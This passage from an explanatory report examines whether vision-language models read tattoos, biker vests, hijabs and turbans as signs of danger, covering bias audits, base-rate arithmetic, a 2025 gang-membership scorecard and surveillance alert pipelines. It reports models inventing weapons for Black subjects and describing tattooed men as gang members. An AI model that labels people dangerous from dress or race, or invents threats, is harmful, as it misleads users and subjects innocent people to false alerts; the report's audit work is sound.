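A word count also doesn't show whether an answer accuses someone or defends him. GPT-4o's list for tattooed men includes "stigma", "prejudices" and "stereotypes", so some of its answers may have described unfair treatment of these men. "He looks like a criminal" and "people wrongly take him for a criminal" would each add one to the count for "criminal".

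### Why the ratings barely changed

The same team asked the five open models to rate people from 1 to 10 on first impression at a job interview, job performance, warmth and competence. Most differences between groups were small. The average first-impression ratings for men were as follows.

| Model | Tattooed men | Skinny men | Obese men |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 7.54 | 7.50 | 2.43 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.57 | 8.69 | 8.50 |
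| LLaVA-7b | 7.78 | 8.00 | 7.13 |
| LLaVA-13b | 7.56 | 7.94 | 6.40 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 7.23 | 7.21 | 7.02 |

The models rated tattooed men at most about 0.4 points lower than skinny men, and two models rated them very slightly higher. BakLLaVA's result can't be due to ratings that never change, because it gave obese men an average of 2.43. Some of the other ratings are less informative. LLaVA-Gemma's average competence rating was between 7.00 and 7.02 for all ten combinations of gender and physical characteristic, so it would probably have shown no bias whatever associations the model had.

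The ratings and the word lists are compatible, partly because they measure different things. A word makes the list if it is more common in answers about one group than in answers about others, even if it is rare in both. Suppose a model uses "gang" in 2 of every 1,000 answers about tattooed men and 1 of every 1,000 about other people. The word scores 1 and makes the list, but 998 of every 1,000 answers about tattooed men don't contain it. An average rating reflects all the answers, most of which may be ordinary.

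The ratings also depend on what the model was asked. The prompts gave the person's job and asked how well they would do it, or how friendly or capable they looked. A florist can be good at arranging flowers and still look intimidating. BakLLaVA gave tattooed men its highest competence rating of any group, 7.95, but its prompt described a 10 as "competent and assertive". If the model associated tattoos with toughness, that could have raised this score and also produced words such as "intimidating" and "outlaw". The same model rated tattooed men lower than skinny men on warmth, at 6.87 against 7.44.

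A model could give a tattooed applicant a respectable score for job ability and still describe him less favorably. When GPT-4o listed keywords for people's characteristics, it used the fewest words associated with competence for tattooed men in most of the eight occupations the team examined. For computer programmers, it used a rounded average of 0 such words for tattooed men and 2 for both skinny and young men.

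Howard and colleagues asked for five keywords about trustworthiness and analyzed the answers for toxic language. They measured the gap between the most and least toxic answers within a set of matching pictures. For BakLLaVA, that gap was at least 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a tenth of the sets that varied physical characteristics and gender. Each of these sets included obese, old, young and skinny people as well as tattooed people, so it is unclear from this figure whether tattoos caused any of the toxic answers.

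For a doorbell camera, the written description is probably a greater concern than the threat score. An owner who reads "tough-looking man, possibly a gang member" will be alarmed even if the score is an unremarkable 5. No one in these studies asked the models for both a description and a threat score for the same person, so it is unknown how often the two would conflict.

### Religious dress

Researchers have tested multimodal models for religious bias more often than for bias against particular religious clothing. *VLBiasBench* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) covers nine categories, including religion, with 46,848 synthetic images and 128,342 test items. It evaluated 15 open models and two closed ones.

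In part of the benchmark, the models write a story about the person in the picture. A program called VADER scores how positive or negative the language is, from −1 to 1. The team averages these scores for each group and uses the difference between the highest and lowest averages as a measure of bias. If stories about people of one religion had the highest average, 0.6, and stories about people of another had the lowest, 0.4, the difference would be 0.2.

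This method can show that a model writes more negatively about one religious group, but not that clothing is the reason. The team generated pictures from separate prompts for each group, so faces, settings and clothes could all differ. The method also measures negative language rather than judgments of risk, so a sympathetic story about a woman in a hijab who fled a war could score as negative because it contains words such as "war" and "fear".

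The wording of the request also encouraged emotional answers. In the version for race, Wang and colleagues told models to use the person's racial information and said it was best for the answer to have "a certain emotional tendency". They had first asked only for a story based on the image, but most models just described the picture. This is mildly reassuring about everyday use, since a model that needs prompting to say anything emotional about a stranger may not say unprompted that he looks like a terrorist. But the people who write instructions for security cameras may well ask for such judgments.

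The word lists from Howard and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about hijabs and turbans, though the study did not set out to vary either one. Its pictures came from prompts about race and gender, and headscarves evidently appeared in some pictures of Middle Eastern women. Four of the five open models had "hijab" on their lists for these women, alongside words such as "modesty", "religious" and "conservative". InstructBLIP's list also had "oppressive". None of those four lists included a word for crime or terrorism. The fifth model, LLaVA-7b, had "terrorist" on its list but not "hijab".

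That hints that these models associated the hijab more with piety than with danger. It is weak evidence, because a list doesn't show which words appeared in the same answer. The models may have mentioned a hijab in some answers and made a more negative inference from it in others.

The effect of a turban seems to have depended on the wearer's apparent ethnicity. BakLLaVA's list for Middle Eastern men includes "turban", "suspicious" and "warlord". Its list for Indian men also includes "turban" and "turbaned", but the other words are about food, religion, animals and skin color, not danger. Many of those words are insulting, but the list suggests that a turban alone did not make BakLLaVA describe someone as suspicious. The lists can't settle the question, because the men probably differed in much besides apparent ethnicity.

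A direct test of headscarves would now be fairly easy, because Kolli and colleagues generated and published pictures of their test faces in headscarves, though they didn't show them to the models. They did test caps and beanies, and neither shifted the scores of any age group by more than 0.011. This makes it less likely that covering the hair alone changes a model's judgment, but a hijab, unlike a cap or beanie, also indicates a religion.

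### The same clothes on different people

If a model reacts to clothing or tattoos, the reaction may depend on who is wearing them. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, created a relevant dataset of 200 synthetic pictures showing 50 everyday scenes. Each scene has four versions, one each with a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman, and the clothes and setting stay nearly the same.

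Ten of the scenes could suggest a crime. In one, the question is whether a person in a ski mask is a skier or a mugger. In another, it is whether a person with a bandanna around their head is peaceful or violent. These scenes are the closest any of these audits came to directly testing danger and dress together.

Fraser and Kiritchenko put these questions to four models from 2023. They scored an innocent answer as 1, a criminal one as −1 and anything else as 0. No model's scores showed a statistically significant difference between Black and White people. But each model gave only 60 answers per race, across ten very different scenes, so only a fairly large gap would have been significant.

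Open-ended prompts also revealed invented weapons. Asked to describe or write about a person in a ski mask, mPLUG-Owl mentioned a gun that wasn't in the picture when the subject was Black. In a scene with a baseball bat, it added a handgun for the Black man and a knife for the White woman. These inventions are potentially more dangerous than a stereotype, because a homeowner might reasonably ignore a remark that a visitor looks rough, but a report of a gun sounds like something the camera recorded.

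The bias was not always against Black people. When the people pictured wore ski masks, miniGPT-4 used "criminal" and "suspicious" disproportionately only for the White man, while mPLUG-Owl suggested suspicious intentions for all four people. The most consistent racial pattern appeared when people wore orange jumpsuits next to a chain-link fence. All four models associated the Black man with crime, three associated the White man with crime, and none associated the White woman with it. In one mPLUG-Owl answer, she described herself as a hard worker and a professional.

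An orange jumpsuit isn't a marker in the sense used here, and in that setting it really could indicate that someone is a prisoner. The scene is useful because it shows models drawing different conclusions from the same clothes. But it doesn't show how much the clothes contributed, because there was no matching picture of each person in ordinary dress. To find out whether race changes the effect of a mask, a researcher would need all four combinations:

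interaction = [f(Black, mask) − f(Black, no mask)] − [f(White, mask) − f(White, no mask)]

Suppose a model gives a Black man a threat score of 4 without a mask and 6 with one, and a White man 3 and 5. The Black man scores one point higher with or without the mask, and the mask adds two points for both men. The model is biased by race and by the mask, but the interaction is zero because the mask's effect doesn't depend on race. Fraser and Kiritchenko had only the masked pictures, so they couldn't distinguish this case from one in which the mask raised the Black man's score more than the White man's.

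Kolli and colleagues compared pictures with and without each feature, and race made little difference to their average results. Streetwear shifted scores by −0.032 for faces they labeled African and −0.033 for faces they labeled European. A facial tattoo shifted scores by +0.016 and +0.008, respectively. However, their scores cover 25 mostly unrelated traits, and the crime words that Howard and colleagues found for tattooed people varied by race. The effect of these features could therefore depend on race only in judgments about crime.

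A hoodie is the other garment in Fraser and Kiritchenko's pictures that people often associate with suspicion, but the researchers used it to study social status. Their questions included whether the person was wealthy or poor and whether the person lived in the inner city or the suburbs. Three of the four models tended to rate White people as higher in status, and the difference was significant for two. Yet the hoodie was one of the scenes in which Black people received their highest status ratings, while plain casual clothes produced some of their lowest. The researchers cautioned that results for single scenes are not robust, but a model may not have absorbed every stereotype people hold about clothing.

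### Biker gear

No published audit appears to have shown a model the same person with and without a biker vest. The closest evidence comes from Howard and colleagues, who tested six models and found that all of them used "biker" and "gang" disproportionately for tattooed men. A leather vest with club patches is a much clearer sign of a biker than a tattoo is, so a model would very likely call the man at the door a biker. No one seems to have tested whether it would also call him a gang member or raise his threat score.

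There also seems to be no comparable public test of the strongest current models. The GPT-4o results come from a version released in May 2024, and Gemma 4 is recent but small. Newer models may react less to clothing, just as Gemma 4 reacted less than its predecessor, or may refuse to judge strangers. They may also better recognize what a club patch means, which could make their descriptions more accurate and their stereotypes more specific.

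The missing test could use Kolli and colleagues' method for putting the same 500 people in different outfits. A researcher could generate one full-body picture of each person in a biker vest and one in a plain jacket, then ask the model whether the person is dangerous or harmless. At 12 questions per picture, that would take 12,000 answers from each model, compared with about 4.7 million in the original study.

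## Can a lawful marker be evidence of danger?

A lawful marker can be evidence of danger, but it is usually very weak evidence, and for most markers no one has measured how weak. Violence is so rare that someone with a marker three times as common among violent people as among harmless ones could still be 99.7% likely to be harmless. A marker could matter more when a person's conduct has already made danger plausible, but weighing it properly requires figures that don't seem to exist for vests, turbans or hijabs.

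The argument for counting markers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some markers are more common among people who commit violence than among people who don't.
2. An accurate judgment uses all the available evidence.
3. So a model that judges danger should count those markers.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a model should be as accurate as possible, however much this harms the people who wear the marker.

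### What a marker adds when violence is rare

Suppose the first premise is true of some marker. Of 100,000 people, 100 intend violence, so the base rate of violent intent is 0.1%. The marker appears on 15% of those 100 and 5% of everyone else. It is therefore three times as common among dangerous people as among harmless ones, which means its likelihood ratio is 3. These figures are invented, and probably overstate the marker's value as evidence.

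| | Wear the marker | Don't wear it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intend violence | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,010 | 94,990 | 100,000 |

A guard who stopped every wearer would stop 5,010 people to find 15 violent ones, and would miss the other 85. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the marker = odds before × likelihood ratio

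The odds of violence are 1 to 999 for people overall and three times higher for wearers of the marker, at 1 to 333. This means about 0.3% of wearers are violent. That figure is easily confused with the share of violent people who wear the marker, which is 15%, or fifty times larger. Even if all 100 violent people wore the marker, only about 2% of wearers would be violent.

This doesn't make the marker useless. A guard who stopped 5,010 people at random would find about 5 violent ones, not 15. Whether the extra 10 justify concentrating the stops on wearers depends on what a stop costs and what it prevents. If C is the cost of stopping a harmless person and B is the benefit of stopping a violent one, a stop is worthwhile on average when

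probability of violence > C / (B + C)

If B is 500 times C, the threshold is about 0.2%, and the marker moves the probability across it, from 0.1% to 0.3%. Someone guarding against a catastrophe could therefore have a reason to act on very weak evidence. But C has to include the harm a harmless man suffers from being stopped repeatedly, not just once, and a homeowner who gets about 330 false alerts for every real one will probably stop reading them.

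A system that combines many signs, as a supporter of weighing markers might propose, can still flag innocent people. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) considers a system that checks 1,000 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least 15. If an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, the chance of a false alert is about 0.0226%, or about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. The chance is this high because any 15 matches trigger an alert, and an innocent person matches 5 attributes on average. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance would be only about 3 in 10³⁵.

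This error rate is much lower than the guard's, but it rises steeply for people who happen to match more of the list. If members of one group have a 1% chance of matching each attribute, they average 10 matches, and the same formula gives a false alert rate of about 8.3%, roughly 370 times as high. A man with a beard, boots, a leather vest and several tattoos could easily be in such a group if the list came from photographs of gang members.

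### Where a marker could matter

The case for weighing markers is strongest when there is already serious doubt about someone. Suppose a man has been trying the back door of a house, and his conduct alone puts the chance that he intends harm at 50%. Those odds are 1 to 1, so a marker with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the owner would call the police at 60%, she would call with the marker but not without it.

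For that to be right, someone must have measured the ratio, and it must hold among people who behave as this man does:

likelihood ratio = P(marker | harm, conduct) / P(marker | no harm, conduct)

A marker can be more common among harmful people than harmless ones overall, yet add no evidence of harm once other facts are known. Suppose 22% of night visitors and 2% of daytime visitors wear vests, whether or not they intend harm. Suppose also that 65% of harmful visitors and 15% of harmless ones come at night. Then 15% of harmful visitors and 5% of harmless ones wear vests, a ratio of 3, but the ratio is 1 among people who visit at the same time of day.

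Harmful visitors in vests: 0.65 × 0.22 + 0.35 × 0.02 = 15%

Harmless visitors in vests: 0.15 × 0.22 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 5%

The overall ratio is again 3, but among night visitors vests are equally common in both groups, and the same is true among day visitors. The vest therefore adds no information for a system that already takes the hour into account. If the system triples the odds anyway, it counts the hour twice and raises the probability for the man at the back door to 75%, when it should have stayed at 50%.

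So the second premise is correct in principle, but using all the evidence requires knowing how the pieces overlap. A developer who doesn't know this may get more accurate results by leaving out a weak sign than by guessing its weight. The ratio can also change once people learn that a system uses the marker. A burglar can leave his vest at home, but a woman who wears a hijab as a religious duty can't take it off so easily. The marker would then become rarer among dangerous people, and the system would still count it against the harmless people who wear it.

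### Do people with tattoos or club patches offend more?

Tattoos are the marker with the most data, but the data conflict. *Case Judgments And Juror Perceptions Of The Stereotypical Defendant* (Sorby, 2020) cites earlier estimates that 15% to 32% of prison inmates have tattoos, compared with 24% of American adults aged 18 to 50. Dividing the inmate figures by the adult figure gives a likelihood ratio between about 0.6 and 1.3. At the lower end, a tattoo would be slight evidence that someone is not a prisoner. The estimates come from different samples and are around twenty years old, so they are weak evidence about whether tattoos are more common among prisoners.

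Hedrih (2023) writes in *People with permanent tattoos are more likely to be arrested* that tattoos are much more common among inmates than in the general population. He also describes *Tattoos as a Stigmatizing Label* (Rima, Aldabegenova and colleagues, 2023), which used a survey that followed American teenagers from the mid-1990s into their twenties and thirties. In the last round, 15,701 people were still taking part. Participants with tattoos reported more delinquency. Their self-reports are better evidence for the first premise than the inmate figures because they don't depend on whom the police chose to arrest.

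Rima and colleagues then controlled for self-reported offending, self-control, delinquent friends and demographic factors. Compared with men without tattoos, tattooed men still had more than 2.5 times the odds of arrest, 1.8 times the odds of conviction and twice the odds of incarceration. For tattooed women, the odds were 1.75, 1.68 and 1.9 times those of women without tattoos. The researchers suggest that a tattoo may act as a label that affects how the justice system treats people.

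That is plausible but not proven. The survey asked only whether people had a permanent tattoo, not whether anyone could see it, and a tattoo under a shirt can't influence an officer on the street. People may also underreport their crimes, or get tattoos in prison. But there is separate evidence that courts react to appearance. Maryland Today's *The Appearance of Bias* reports that the criminologist Brian Johnson compared booking photos with sentences and found that offenders with visible tattoos or scars received tougher penalties.

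Criminal records are a poor source for the likelihood ratio. If officers and judges treat tattooed people more harshly for the same conduct, the records will overstate how dangerous those people are. A model trained on them would then learn that bias along with any real difference in offending.

The type of tattoo probably matters more than whether someone has one. Sorby's review describes a 2011 study in which convicts with visible antisocial tattoos had a higher risk of reoffending than those with friendly tattoos or none. It also cites research that found almost no personality or behavioral differences between tattooed and untattooed people in a more diverse sample. A single ratio for all tattoos would therefore be wrong for both swastikas and roses, because it averages over them.

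The same goes for a biker vest. Arjan Blokland and colleagues compared about 600 men whom Dutch police had identified as members of outlaw motorcycle clubs with a sample of other motorcyclists. The club members were more likely to have convictions, including for violent crimes. This supports the first premise when a patch names such a club, though police may be more likely to know about members who have records. It doesn't support treating a plain leather vest as a warning. And the owner can't tell from a conviction at some point in a man's life how likely he is to do harm at her door that afternoon.

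Nobody appears to have published a likelihood ratio for a hijab, a turban or a nose ring.

### What people read into markers

Without data on danger, a developer might use human impressions instead, for example by training a model on people's ratings of photographs. Experiments show that people react to markers, but their reactions measure only perceived danger or dishonesty.

Hellyer et al. (2026) tested whether religious dress affects trust in Turkey, where most people are Muslim. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,170 adults face to face and showed each person six profiles with photographs. The photographs were of four women and four men, each edited into three versions. The women had uncovered hair, a headscarf called a türban, or a black chador that covered everything but the face. The men had no beard, a full beard with a mustache, or a full beard with a trimmed mustache,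 a style common among the most conservative Muslims.

People then imagined losing a wallet and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the person pictured was to return it with everything in it.

| Change from no religious marker | Effect on trust rating |
|---|---|
| Türban | +0.09 (not statistically significant) |
| Chador | −0.94 |
| Full beard with mustache | −0.68 |
| Full beard with trimmed mustache | −1.28 |

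By comparison, giving the person a high-status job such as doctor or lawyer raised the rating by 0.71. More religious respondents trusted women in the türban more than women with uncovered hair, but even they trusted bearded men less. One reason is that people inferred political views as well as piety from the markers. The sociologist Ozan Aksoy, a co-author, said in the University of Oxford's *Religious markers reduce perceived trustworthiness in Muslim-majority country, study finds* that assumptions about politics or attractiveness often outweighed any trust gained from seeming devout.

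The study shows that a marker's effect depends on who sees it and on what it means in that country's politics. It doesn't show whether women in chadors are any less likely to return a lost wallet, because no one in the study lost one. A model trained on these ratings might therefore learn nothing about honesty, though it would learn a good deal about Turkish politics.

Unkelbach, Forgas and Denson (2008), in *The turban effect*, came closer to measuring perceived danger. They had 66 Australian students play a computer game in which people appeared on balconies holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a coffee mug. The students had 800 milliseconds to shoot or hold fire, and earned points for shooting only the armed ones. Every person appeared both bareheaded and in a white turban or hijab, with a gun equally often in each case, so headgear did not indicate who was armed.

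The headgear still affected the students. On a measure of bias where 1 is neutral and lower numbers mean a greater readiness to shoot, the average was 0.872 for people in turbans or hijabs and 0.935 for the same people bareheaded. The students were also slightly worse at telling guns from harmless objects when the person wore headgear. The effect was strongest among students who had been put in a good mood, which the researchers took as a sign of stereotyping rather than hostility.

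The result comes from 59 students, after the team excluded seven who were too slow, and some later experiments have not found that headgear matters. But the design is useful because it reveals an error that accuracy alone can't excuse. One could argue that the respondents in Turkey knew something about bearded men, but one couldn't make a similar argument for the students.

*Criminal stereotypes in the courtroom* (Funk and Todorov, 2013) found in three studies that a facial tattoo affected whether people judged a defendant guilty but did not lead to a harsher punishment. The tattoo affected judgments of guilt only by changing how criminal the defendant looked. That is a bad basis for a verdict, because looking like a criminal was not part of the case against him.

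Sorby tested tattoos on the neck, which are more common. She gave 426 people an account of an assault outside a bar and a picture of the defendant with an aggressive tattoo, a non-aggressive one or none. In the account, an eyewitness was 75% confident of the identification. About 32% of participants voted guilty. The tattoo had no significant direct effect on the verdict, but it did affect how criminal the man looked, and people who thought he looked more criminal were more likely to convict him. Among those who voted guilty, confidence was higher for men with the non-aggressive tattoo than for men with none (5.7 against 5.2 out of 7), which is hard to explain as a reaction to a threatening design.

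Sorby describes the case of Keith Jackson, who faced a homicide charge in Washington, D.C., in 2004 and asked to hide the teardrop tattoo on his face from the jury. The judge refused. An appeals court upheld his conviction and saw no reason to believe that the tattoo had made jurors think he was violent. The experiments suggest the court was too confident, although they can't show what influenced that jury.

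### A scorecard that counted tattoos and dress

In 2025 the US government used a form, not an AI system, to give tattoos and clothing fixed weights in a decision with very serious consequences. The officer who completed the form and the supervisor who approved the result faced the same problem as a model's developer, which is deciding how much a visible sign should count.

President Trump had invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, against members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The Justice Department's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025), dated March 14, included a scorecard with 20 items, among them these:

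| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Admitting membership to an officer | 10 |
| Court records that identify the person as a member | 5 |
| Tattoos that denote membership or loyalty | 4 |
| Insignia or dress known to indicate allegiance | 4 |
| Law enforcement or intelligence reports that identify the person as a member | 4 |
| Credible statements from victims, community members or informants | 3 |
| Living with known members | 2 |

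Officers were to treat anyone with 8 or more points as a member. With 6 or 7 points, they had to consult a supervisor and government lawyers, and with 5 or fewer they were not to confirm membership at that time. A tattoo and an item of clothing were enough to reach 8. But if every point came from symbols or associations, as in this example, the form required the officer to consult a supervisor and the lawyers before deciding.

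Adding points can be a sound way to combine evidence. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule turns multiplication into addition:

log odds after = log odds before + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + ...

Each LR is the likelihood ratio of one item. The method works if the points are proportional to the logarithms of these ratios and the items are independent among members and among nonmembers. Tattoos and clothes often aren't independent. A basketball fan may have both a Michael Jordan tattoo and a Chicago Bulls jersey, and giving him 4 points for each counts his interest in basketball twice. The guidance presents no data to justify the point values. The form also has no negative points, so a clean record could not lower anyone's score.

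The form also didn't specify which tattoos or clothes indicated allegiance. Popular Information reported that government material in a court case over the deportations treated Jordan's "Jumpman" logo and "high-end urban street wear" as signs of membership. A Border Patrol intelligence unit had been more cautious in an October 2023 note, which the civil liberties lawyer Sarabia Roman (2025) filed with the court in *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman*. The unit listed tattoos of trains, AK-47s and stars on the shoulders as possible signs of the gang, but it attributed Bulls clothing and tattoos of clocks and roses to Venezuelan culture and did not consider them definite indicators. If harmless Venezuelans wear something as often as gang members do, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should add no points.

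That March, the government flew 238 Venezuelans it accused of gang membership to a prison in El Salvador. Relatives of several men denied any connection to the gang. One of the deportees was Andry Hernández Romero, a makeup artist who had entered the United States legally to seek asylum. According to Caracas Chronicles' *How Air Jordan Can Land You In a Salvadoran Prison* (2025), an immigration official judged him to be a member solely because of a crown tattooed on each wrist, above the words "mom" and "dad". If that account is complete, the official's judgment would not have met the scorecard's own standard, because tattoos alone earn only 4 points.

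Reason's *Deported for Innocent Tattoos?* quotes the administration as saying it had verified every deportee's connection to the gang. Robert Cerna, an immigration enforcement official, told the court that officers had vetted each man and did not rely on tattoos alone. That may be true of many of the men, but the government released little evidence that outsiders could check. El Salvador sent the prisoners to Venezuela in July 2025 in an exchange.

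The courts mostly considered other questions. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Proclamation Invocation of the Alien Enemies Act* records that a federal judge temporarily blocked deportations under the Act on March 15 and that an appeals court refused, two to one, to lift the order. The Supreme Court lifted it on April 7 because the men had brought the wrong kind of case in the wrong place. But all nine justices agreed that the government must give people notice and a chance to challenge their removal. In its guidance, the Justice Department had told officers to inform detainees that they had no right to a hearing, an appeal or judicial review.

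In September 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the gang's conduct was not the kind of invasion the Act covers, but the full court then agreed to rehear the case. That December a federal judge in Washington ruled that the government had denied due process to the men it sent to El Salvador under the Act. Neither ruling was about whether a crown or a basketball jersey is good evidence of gang membership.

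### Can an accurate generalization wrong someone?

Better data could fix some of the scorecard's faults. A separate objection is that judging a person by a generalization can wrong them even when the generalization is accurate. Philosophers have mostly discussed this in relation to race, and a well-known example involves the Black historian John Hope Franklin. In 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, he hosted a dinner at his club in Washington. A woman there handed him her coat check and told him to bring her coat. If most of the Black men in the club were staff, it may have been reasonable for her to guess that he was too.

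Tamar Szabó Gendler used the example in a 2011 paper on implicit bias. She argued that people who live in a society with racial inequalities face a dilemma. If they absorb the statistics, the resulting associations will distort how they see and remember individuals. If they try to avoid using the statistics, they ignore relevant information about base rates. Either way, they lose accuracy. Her argument is a problem for the second premise, even setting fairness aside, because it implies that using a true generalization can make other judgments worse. Gendler was writing about human minds, but a model that learns to associate vests with gangs might similarly misread an ambiguous object in a biker's hand.

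Rima Basu goes further and argues that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. On her view, moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief requires, an idea philosophers call moral encroachment. Franklin was entitled to more than a guess based on his skin color, given the history of such guesses, even if the guess was likely to be right.

Georgi Gardiner replies that ordinary standards of evidence already explain much of what went wrong. The woman treated Franklin as though she knew he was on the staff, when statistics about the club might at most support the belief that he probably was. If that is right, people who respect their evidence will avoid the mistake without needing a special moral standard.

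Gardiner's reply applies to most of what a model might generate about the man in the vest. In the invented population, the evidence supports "this man is about 99.7% likely to be harmless". A description such as "possible gang member, use caution" goes far beyond that. The usual philosophical puzzle is about a stereotype that fits most members of a group. It doesn't arise here, because "people in vests are dangerous" would be false of 333 wearers for every one it fitted.

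The reply is less helpful when a system gives only a correct probability. If the score is 0.3% with the vest and 0.1% without it, nobody has claimed more than the evidence supports. Basu's objection could still apply to the owner who treats her visitor as a statistic, but it is harder to apply to the camera, which has no relationship with him. Those who favor weighing markers can also point out that insurers charge young drivers more because of their age, and that few people think this wrongs the careful ones. Someone injured by a violent visitor also has a moral claim, even if the warning would have depended on a generalization.

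People choose some of these markers, which complicates the comparison with race. A man who sews a club's patch on his vest wants strangers to know that he belongs to the club, so a model that identifies the patch correctly has inferred only what he chose to announce. Inferring that he is violent requires separate evidence. The argument from choice is even weaker for a woman in a hijab, who may not regard wearing it as a choice and is announcing her faith, if anything. Even if her risk score were accurate, she would have reason to ask why people who share her religion should bear the burden of protecting others.

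## Do these readings change what AI agents do?

These readings probably change what agents do in some systems, but no published experiment appears to have varied only a vest, a tattoo or a hijab and measured both the model's description and the agent's action. The closest studies varied a pedestrian's stated religion or an applicant's whole photograph, or recorded how models responded to real footage. They show that small details can change decisions and that what a model writes about people is a poor predictor of how it will treat them.

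### From a caption to an alert

In some systems, a captioning model describes each video frame, a scoring model that receives only text turns the captions into a number, and ordinary software sends an alert if the number passes a threshold. LAVAD, a research system for finding unusual events in video, works roughly this way. It combines frame captions over time and has a language model convert them into anomaly scores, according to *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026).

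Suppose the man in the vest is waiting at the door. The captioning model could describe the same frame in either of these ways:

- "A man in a black leather vest with patches is standing at the door."
- "A rough-looking man in a gang vest is loitering at the door."

The second caption contains three judgments that the frame doesn't support. The scoring model never receives the picture, so it can't distinguish an unsupported word like "gang" from a supported one like "door". A high score would be a sensible response to that caption, so a developer who tested the scoring model alone would find nothing wrong with it.

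Combining captions over time could make the problem worse. If the man waits ten seconds and the system captions one frame per second, the scoring model may receive "gang vest" ten times and count one mistake as ten separate observations. Even an accurate caption carries some risk, because the scoring model may have its own associations with the word "biker".

*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for both steps in a study of driving decisions. The researchers had the multimodal model Qwen-3-VL describe 3,346 street scenes and told it to call pedestrians only "pedestrians", but it still mentioned a pedestrian's gender 258 times. They removed those mentions, then added personal details back in a controlled way and asked text-only models whether the car should stop.

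One of those models, Qwen-3, chose to stop in 92% of scenes when the description gave no gender, but in only 61% when it described the pedestrian as female. Qwen-3 received only text, so the picture can't explain the difference. The experiment didn't include clothing, so we can only infer that adding "in a biker vest" could change a decision in the same way.

### A small shift near a threshold

How much a biased score matters depends on how close people's scores already are to the threshold. Suppose harmless visitors in plain jackets receive threat scores that average 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary, is 0.05, and the system sends an alert at 0.50. If the scores follow a bell curve, then

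alert rate = 1 − Φ((threshold − average score) / standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The threshold is two standard deviations above the average, so about 2.3% of these visitors trigger an alert.

If the same visitors wear vests and the marker effect is 0.03, their average score rises to 0.43. The threshold is then only 1.4 standard deviations above their average, and the alert rate rises to 8.1%. That is about 3.5 times as many false alerts, from a shift that would be easy to dismiss in a table of average scores.

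The same marker effect has very different consequences when the average score is higher or lower:

| Average score in a plain jacket | Alert rate in a jacket | Alert rate in a vest | Extra alerts per 10,000 visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 3 |
| 0.40 | 2.3% | 8.1% | 580 |
| 0.45 | 15.9% | 34.5% | 1,859 |

If the maker raised the threshold by 0.10, the effect would be the same as moving from the middle row to the top one. The owner would get far fewer false alerts, but the relative disparity would grow, with vest wearers about 11 times as likely as other visitors to cause one.

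The difference is larger for someone who visits many doors. If the scores at different doors are independent, a courier who rings 20 such doorbells a day would trigger at least one alert on about 37% of days in a plain jacket and 81% in a vest.

A marker's effect can also do more damage when it varies between people than when it is uniform. Kolli and colleagues found that a small average shift can hide large shifts for individuals. If a vest added 0.30 to the scores of one visitor in ten and nothing to the rest, the average effect would still be 0.03, but about 12% of visitors in vests would trigger alerts.

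### Thresholds in surveillance and shops

Recent systems use model verdicts in much the same way, though their thresholds work differently. VESSI, which Cavasin and colleagues built, helps police investigators sift through surveillance footage. It takes one frame per second and asks a multimodal model a yes-or-no question about a particular crime, such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" If the model answers yes with high enough confidence, the system saves the frame as an alert for a person to review.

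VESSI calculates its confidence figure by averaging the model's highest probability for each fragment of its answer. The figure measures the model's certainty about its wording, and Cavasin and colleagues say that it isn't the probability that a crime occurred.

They set each model's threshold at the tenth-highest confidence among its yes answers, which leaves a shortlist of about ten frames. If a marker changed the model's confidence, the length of the list would barely change, but different people could be on it. An investigator who monitored only the number of alerts would not notice the difference.

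The team tested four models with about 7 billion parameters each. To check the models, it labeled 5,909 frames by hand as showing the crime in question or not.

| Model | Yes answers when the crime was not visible | Yes answers when it was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6% | 25% |
| LLaVA | 18% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 55% | 78% |
| InstructBLIP | 82% | 95% |

These rates were measured before the confidence filter was applied, so most of the wrong answers would not reach an investigator. Even so, they suggest that choosing a different model could change the number of false alarms far more than the marker effect does in the example above. The wording of the question also mattered. When it asked whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the crime, LLaVA answered "uncertain" for about 80% of frames, which VESSI treated as no alert.

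VESSI has two useful protections against judging people by their clothes. Its questions are about what people do, and it keeps the original frame with its timestamp, so a reviewer can see if a reported fight is, for example, two men in leather vests hugging. Cavasin and colleagues did not test whether clothing affected the answers.

In shops, too, a model's judgment can quickly lead to a confrontation. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (Yagersew, 2026) describes a system called Paza that first uses cheaper software to look for certain behavior. The system sends five cropped pictures of a shopper to a multimodal model only if the shopper stays in view for at least three seconds and also comes close to an object, moves a hand toward the body or appears to pick something up.

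The instruction lists actions such as putting an item in a pocket or tucking it under clothing. The model returns a verdict of "confirmed", "uncertain" or "normal", a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a written description. Both "confirmed" and "uncertain" raise an alert. Since "uncertain" covers scores from 30 to 70, a rise in the score from 29 to 31 could send staff after someone.

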